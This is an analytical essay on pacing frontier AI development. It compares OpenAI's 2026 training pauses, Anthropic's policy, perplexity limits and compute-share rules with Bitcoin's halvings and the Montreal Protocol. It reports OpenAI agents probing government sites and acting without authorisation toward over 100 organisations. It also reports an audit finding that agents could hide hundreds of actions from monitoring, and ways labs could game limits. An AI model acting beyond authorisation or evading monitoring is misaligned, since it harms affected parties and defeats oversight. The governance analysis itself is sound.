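On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on AI capabilities. They argued that common standards would keep more cautious companies from losing out. OpenAI said then that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). The article gives no figure for the disadvantage, and OpenAI had a reason to stress it because it was asking for rules that would bind its rivals.

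With the baseline numbers in Gan's model, a two-week delay would cost a lab about 1.3% of its expected earnings, which suggests that such a short pause need not be ruinous. OpenAI did not stop all its work, which would make the loss smaller, but losing a customer to a rival's new release could make it larger. The safeguards may cost more over time because the expense continues after training restarts. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

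People outside OpenAI also had trouble telling what kind of decision the pauses were. 刘 reports that some online commenters suspected a company could use safety to explain away a training run that was going badly. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company was short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan for that reason.

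A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had to protect itself. It ended up notifying more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down. Continuing to train without fixing the problem could have brought more victims and stricter regulation. The pauses are therefore good evidence that a lab will stop after a visible failure that others can blame it for. They are weaker evidence that a lab will stop over a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, which Anthropic's original promise was meant to cover.

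Anthropic itself offers a better example of that kind of restraint. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks for its next frontier model, and said no safety incident had prompted the delay. The delay was longer than either of OpenAI's announced stoppages, and it came after Anthropic had removed the promise to pause from its policy. A company can evidently drop a commitment and still do what it described, but rivals can't plan around a delay that the company decides on at the time.

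The pauses also fit poorly with Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that only the most capable system creates danger. OpenAI was trying to catch up with Anthropic in the summer of 2026, and its models still caused trouble. If the same is true of worse accidents, the leader cannot make the race safe on its own by waiting, and a company that is behind cannot safely develop at full speed until it catches up.

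### A petition and an accord

In July 2026, before OpenAI announced its first pause, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned about the pressure not to slow down alone. Their signatures matter because labs depend on skilled staff who could leave, and because employees know more than outsiders about how their companies make decisions. But the petition doesn't bind their employers. A company that ignored it wouldn't be breaking a promise of its own, and would lose something only if the signers were prepared to act.

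The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, goes further by setting out four layers of controls. But it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast signatories may develop AI. A company can sign it without giving up any of its lead, which makes agreement easier but doesn't remove the fear that a careful lab will be overtaken.

The lack of a speed limit matches President Trump's statements at the time. In late September he agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about the dangers of AI. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that Trump later told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China and intended to stay ahead. A government that sees speed as a national advantage is unlikely to punish its companies for moving fast.

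The accord is formally closer to a common rule than Anthropic's policy because it has more than one signatory. But it has no penalties, so a signatory that stops complying risks only its reputation, and outside inspectors could do little more than publicise the breach.

### Four tests against Bitcoin's rule

The table compares Bitcoin's halving rule with the two companies' conduct. It leaves out the petition, which isn't a rule, and the accord.

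| | Bitcoin's halvings | Anthropic's policy since version 3.0 | OpenAI's pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it? | The people who run nodes and accept the coins | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who checks it? | Every node, at every block | Anthropic, with outside review in some cases | Mainly OpenAI |
| What does a breach cost? | The whole reward for the block | No fixed penalty; possible loss of trust | Nothing fixed, since OpenAI could restart when it chose |
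| Does it depend on competitors? | No | In part | No, though OpenAI wants shared standards |

Since 2023, the companies have made the most progress on oversight. Anthropic's new policy requires experts without major conflicts of interest to review its risk reports, with little or nothing removed, in certain circumstances. None of its models required such a review when the policy took effect, though Anthropic was running trials. In April, the company's trust gained the power to request a review, which is a real improvement because managers no longer have the only say. Staff can also report suspected violations through a protected channel.

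The evaluators METR and Redwood Research carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings in October. A Bitcoin node can verify a miner's claim from the block alone, whereas an AI evaluator needs the lab to grant access and then has to judge a system that changes every few weeks, and the lab would still have the model even if the evaluator found a breach.

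Anthropic now makes part of its restraint depend on its position relative to competitors. OpenAI tried to involve its competitors but did not wait for them. In early September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, and Siddiqui reported on 11 September that agreement could be difficult. Two weeks later OpenAI paused on its own, and it has said it expects to "hit pause" again.

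## Fixed dates, conditional triggers and enforcement

OpenAI itself decided when each of its 2026 pauses began and ended. A schedule would have to specify in advance which quantity it limits, what triggers each step, who measures it, and what happens to a company that refuses to comply. Bitcoin limits the new coins created in each block and halves that limit every 210,000 blocks. Any node can count the blocks, and nodes reject a block that creates more coins than the limit allows.

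AI development has no natural equivalent of Bitcoin's block count. Incentive cuts could be set for a calendar date, which is just as easy to check but unrelated to how dangerous the models are by then. They could instead be triggered when models become dangerous, but somebody would have to judge when that has happened.

### Fixing the date or fixing the risk

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls a restriction unconditional if it applies at the same strength throughout, and conditional if it applies only while some condition holds, such as a model's capabilities exceeding a threshold. A conditional restriction might require one company to slow down but not another, or require the same company to slow down one week but not the next.

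The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, has proposed an unconditional rule in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). From January 2027, companies could use at most 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this cap would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough, and want governments to use it to arrange something more durable. The cap would apply without anyone having to prove that a model was dangerous, but a start date announced well ahead could make labs hurry, as announced cuts in the prize would.

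In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later model, but nobody knows how productive it is. If a rule fixes the share of computing power for each activity, every milestone arrives on the same date regardless of that productivity, but the risk depends on it. If a rule instead caps the hazard, the lab has to wait until it has learned enough to meet the cap, which takes longer when safety research is less productive.

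Gan sets both kinds of rule to cause a 12-month delay when safety research is as productive as the main scenario assumes. If it is half as productive, the fixed shares still cause a 12-month delay, but the cap causes a 25-month delay. If it is a quarter as productive, the cap causes a 52-month delay.

A long delay may let a rival country catch up, so Gan asks when a regulator can promise both a cap on the hazard and a deadline. In the scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed and a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped, so the deadline is 30 months.

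Without any safety research, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, which means a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. The cap is 0.0492 a month, or a chance of about 4.8%. Safety research must therefore cut the hazard by a factor of about 57. Halving it five times would cut it by a factor of 32 and six times by 64, so the lab needs about 5.84 halvings. With all its computing power on safety research, each halving takes 2.94 months:

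5.84 × 2.94 months ≈ 17.2 months

That fits within 30 months. But if safety research were half as productive, each halving would take twice as long and the lab would need more than 34 months. If productivity were below about 57% of the assumed level, the lab could not keep both promises under any rule, whatever order it did its research in.

Even 17.2 months is optimistic, because it leaves no computing power for building the final model. Gan describes a workable plan in which the lab spends a year entirely on safety and then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half. If the rest goes to safety, the plan keeps both promises as long as productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. At that level, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed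 in the main scenario. However, customers get no service from the lab until month 30. The paper doesn't settle whether any plan would work if productivity is between 57% and 69% of the assumed level.

These halvings are much harder to administer than Bitcoin's. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, so a regulator couldn't tell whether a lab had completed two halvings or five. The cap alone also wouldn't guarantee a lower risk. A lab that stayed exactly at the limit for all 30 months would run a 77% risk of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed, although Gan's plan stays far below the limit for most of that time.

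Fixed shares can also do harm. An AI system in use can cause a catastrophe at any time, so slower development exposes people to each system for longer. If safety research achieved nothing, limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. That is an extreme case. In ten versions of the model where safety research works, the same limits lowered the probability by between 15 and 71 points. The cap on hazard had less consistent effects, ranging from a 24-point rise to a 74-point fall. These figures also depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements.

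Gan cites a theoretical result by Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) that a speed limit that adapts as evidence arrives gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning about a technology's dangers. A worst-case guarantee is the outcome a rule ensures even if things go as badly as they can. This favours conditional triggers over a fixed timetable like Bitcoin's, but only if whoever adjusts the limit can observe the evidence and will act on it.

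### Four ways to slow a lab down

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project set out four options for the US government. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) recommends adopting them roughly in order, starting with the simplest, but choosing only one of the second and third. The last column of the table draws on Gan's list of what a regulator would have to observe.

| Option | Example | What someone has to check |
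|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to serving customers | That no computer trains or improves a model |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | What each computer is doing, and that the research is public |
| Older models for AI research | Labs may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Which model the researchers are using |
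| Maximum risk | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself |

The second option leaves at most 5% of computing power for capability research. It also means auditors would not have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which can look alike. They would instead check that the company published all the code and results from its safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share to improve its models would give the improvements to its rivals.

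Lifland and colleagues think the fourth option is best if a government can run it well. It would reward a company for choosing a safer method, even one ten times less efficient, and would let development continue when there was good evidence that it was safe. But risk assessment is subjective, so this option gives an incompetent or malicious government the most discretion.

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues against adopting, for now, rules that require a company to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if everyone can see the edge, the brakes may work less well than the driver expects. No one yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgement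 under heavy commercial pressure. Companies might then carry on as before, but with the auditors' approval.

Anthropic's experience supports the second objection. In February 2026 it could not establish whether its models' biological risk was low or high. An auditor with the same test results would have had the same difficulty, though without a commercial interest in the outcome.

A limit on computing power avoids judging risk, but it still requires a definition of the work it covers. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out that the most robust definition would count everything an AI company does as capability work. That would leave no allowance for safety research, so they exempt some activities. They would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI, and they ignore activities that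 use little computing power. They judge a definition by whether reasonable experts would classify the same activity the same way, which is a much lower standard than agreeing on how dangerous the activity is.

Lifland identifies two ways to cheat on almost any such limit. A company can mislabel what its known computers are doing, or it can do the forbidden work on computers the auditors don't know about. Auditors therefore need a full inventory of a company's computing power as well as a record of its use. They need both to enforce a rule about safeguards too, since a company could switch the safeguards off on hidden machines.

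Of the quantities proposed so far, a share of computing power seems most similar to Bitcoin's block count, because it is a number that an auditor can check without forecasting a catastrophe. But unlike a Bitcoin node, an auditor has to look for anything the company didn't report.

### Limits that rise

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

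The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the ones that actually came next, then:

perplexity = (1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. One that always gives it a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, so a lower perplexity means a better model. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

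Under one proposal, labs would promise not to go below a given perplexity until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a measure of intelligence a week earlier and published the company's own scores. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him admitting that this gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

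Each Bitcoin halving reduces what a miner may claim, while each step here would raise the limit on how capable a model may be. If nobody acts, Bitcoin's next cut still happens, but OpenAI's limit stays where it is. Companies that want to move ahead would therefore have to act, which is an advantage over the Medicare formula, where doctors had to keep winning postponements and did. This also avoids a rush before a cut. The danger is that after each increase, labs could quickly use the discoveries they had saved up while waiting.

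OpenAI has left most practical questions open. Constantin notes that the post doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. The White House Accord also lacks penalties. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, considers this equivalent to having no limits. That seems too harsh if someone independent decides when the safeguards are good enough, but Downes is right if each lab decides for itself, because a lab could then loosen its own limit as easily as Anthropic rewrote its policy.

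Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures in return, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, which measures a model after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic warned that a limit on pretraining would give labs a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety problems. Labs could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

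Pretraining loss can miss large gains in capability. Lorica reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated this gap for models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did at the leading edge, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading labs, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it holds for them, and labs that could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

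Labs could also game the score, perhaps with a very simple trick. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives any word containing a Z a probability of zero, and a single zero in the formula makes the perplexity infinite, so an excellent model would score as a useless one. Auditors would notice this trick, but a company could also change how it splits up words, or train its model to predict something other than the next word. It might be unclear whether such a change was a trick or a better method.

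Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think this party could build a common test for all the labs, and that the rules could improve as people found loopholes. They worry more about the discoveries labs would save up, since a competitor might steal them, or a lab that left the agreement could use them to catch up quickly. Their preferred version would also limit research into better training methods. That would make a breach less rewarding, but auditors would have to track a lab's ongoing research as well as its finished models' scores.

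### How long an agreement can last

A limit that everyone accepts may still become harder to enforce over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers a leading country and a follower six months behind that both agree to stop improving AI. They keep installing chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. The gap between their models stays the same, but the longer the pause lasts, the more computing power a country that cheats can use to close it.

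At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's level. After one year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. A rule that inspectors must find any breach within ten months would be good enough on the first day, but a year later the follower could overtake the leader before the inspectors found anything.

Gan then asks how much inspection both countries would be willing to pay for. In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 1.0 from an open race and 3.2 from a secret advance that the other doesn't detect in time to respond. If the other does detect it in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. If the probability of timely detection is *p*, the average payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*p*, which is no better than cooperating once *p* reaches about 32%.

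The inspectors have to achieve that 32% within a shorter and shorter period, which costs more.

| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Average time in which inspectors must find a breach | Payoff from cooperating, after inspection costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
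| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

An agreement with enough inspection to deter cheating stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. At month 24, both countries would do better in an open race, which has a payoff of 1.0. Halving the cost of inspection would extend the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. With inspection costs unchanged, the agreement would last until month 25.5 if both countries also committed to the same amount of safety research and could verify it, because cooperating would then be safer and worth more.

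Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so month 18.9 isn't a forecast. The example also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains much less by cheating, because in this scenario a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the frozen leader but still lose the race after the leader restarted. However, deterring a rational cheat is a modest aim, since an attempt would still succeed 68% of the time. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could begin at the baseline cost of inspection.

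The shrinking response time matters for plans with long pauses. The AI Futures Project's Plan A has the United States and China stop frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited facilities. Sustaining this five-year pause would require a faster response, a limit on the number of chips each side installs, or much cheaper inspection than in Gan's example.

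A national rule without any foreign agreement could be worse than no rule. Gan estimates an 80% probability of catastrophe when both countries race, and 97% if the leader alone caps its monthly hazard. The cap slows the leader mainly towards the end, when its models are already dangerous, and the follower then catches up and adds a second source of danger. Fixed shares of 5% for capability research and 25% for safety spread the delay more evenly and reduce the probability to 41%. Both figures are based on the assumption that the danger ends when the first country finishes. Like Westover's cliff, they are evidence against triggers that take effect only when the danger is close.

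### How the Montreal Protocol bound competitors

Gan mentions the Montreal Protocol as an agreement that nearly every country joined and whose terms the members could check. Governments signed it in 1987 to protect the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The protocol is probably the best precedent for a scheduled reduction that competitors accepted together.

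The protocol limited each country's production and consumption of CFCs. It defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so governments could calculate it from factory and customs records. The original timetable would only have halved CFC use, but members brought the cuts forward twice in five years. The table gives the main steps for richer countries as a share of their 1986 levels.

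| Year of agreement | Main limits on CFCs |
|---|---|
| 1987 | 100% from 1989, 80% from 1993, 50% from 1998 |
| 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |

Members of the Montreal Protocol could tighten its timetable without negotiating a new treaty. The protocol required them to review the science at least every four years and allowed them to adjust the cuts for chemicals it already covered. If they couldn't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could decide, and the decision also bound members who had voted against it. Since 1990, that majority has had to include most of the developing countries and most of the others. Adding a chemical was harder because it required an amendment that each country had to ratify.

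Adjustable rules are not always weakened. Congress and Ethereum's developers used their power to change the rules to postpone cuts, but the Montreal Protocol's members used theirs to speed cuts up. Evidence of damage to the ozone layer was growing, and chemical companies had found substitutes to sell, so they had less to lose from the cuts than American doctors did.

The protocol also put pressure on countries that stayed outside by restricting their trade with members. From 1990, members had to stop importing CFCs from countries that hadn't joined, and from 1993 they had to stop exporting to them. They later banned imports from these countries of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A factory could not escape the limits by moving to a non-member country and selling back to members. Each new member shrank the market open to non-members, which gave the remaining countries more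 reason to join. A country that hadn't joined could keep trading if it showed it was obeying the limits, so the restrictions encouraged compliance as well as membership.

The protocol also meant that no country had to begin alone, because it took effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986, had ratified it. In this way it resembled the conditional pledges in Han and colleagues' model.

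Poorer countries had used few CFCs and did not want to pay for a problem that richer ones had caused. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members created a fund to cover the additional cost of switching. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The Montreal Protocol's members were patient with Russia, which missed the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production and continued until 2000. They restricted its exports and helped pay to close its factories.

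### What AI would need to copy it

CFCs escape into the air, where scientists can measure them without anyone's permission. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one CFC, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although production should have stopped everywhere by 2010. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. A secret AI training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere. Inspectors can look for chips, buildings and electricity use, but the same data centre can switch between serving customers and training a model.

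Detecting the CFC-11 breach took about six years, which was acceptable because the ozone layer changes slowly and can recover. In Gan's example, a country has 6 to 12 months to respond to a breach. A later correction doesn't help if the breach itself causes a catastrophe.

Trade limits would also be weaker against AI than against CFCs. A CFC factory outside the protocol was worth little without customers in member countries, but a country with a powerful AI model can use it at home, for research or its army, even if nobody else will buy access. Refusing to sell that country advanced chips would be more effective, since a lab needs them to train the model. But this works best against countries that can't make their own chips, and it doesn't remove the ones they already have.

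The hardest feature of the CFC phase-out to copy may be the availability of a substitute. Chemical companies could give up CFCs and sell other refrigerants. A lab that gives up a more capable model has nothing comparable to sell, and a government that wants a military advantage has no harmless alternative to being ahead. A fund could compensate countries without frontier labs for staying out of the race, perhaps with access to approved models, but it could hardly compensate a rival that expected to win.

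An AI agreement would have the advantage that it could start with very few participants. Three or four companies and two governments could cover most frontier development, whereas the Montreal Protocol needed countries with two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption.

The Montreal Protocol's method of adjustment also looks usable. Companies subject to a limit should not be able to loosen it alone, as Anthropic could with its policy, but changing it should not require nearly everyone's consent, as in Bitcoin. The protocol's two-thirds vote with separate majorities is between the two. For AI, the vote could require separate majorities of governments with frontier labs and governments without them, and reviews would have to happen every few months instead of every four years.
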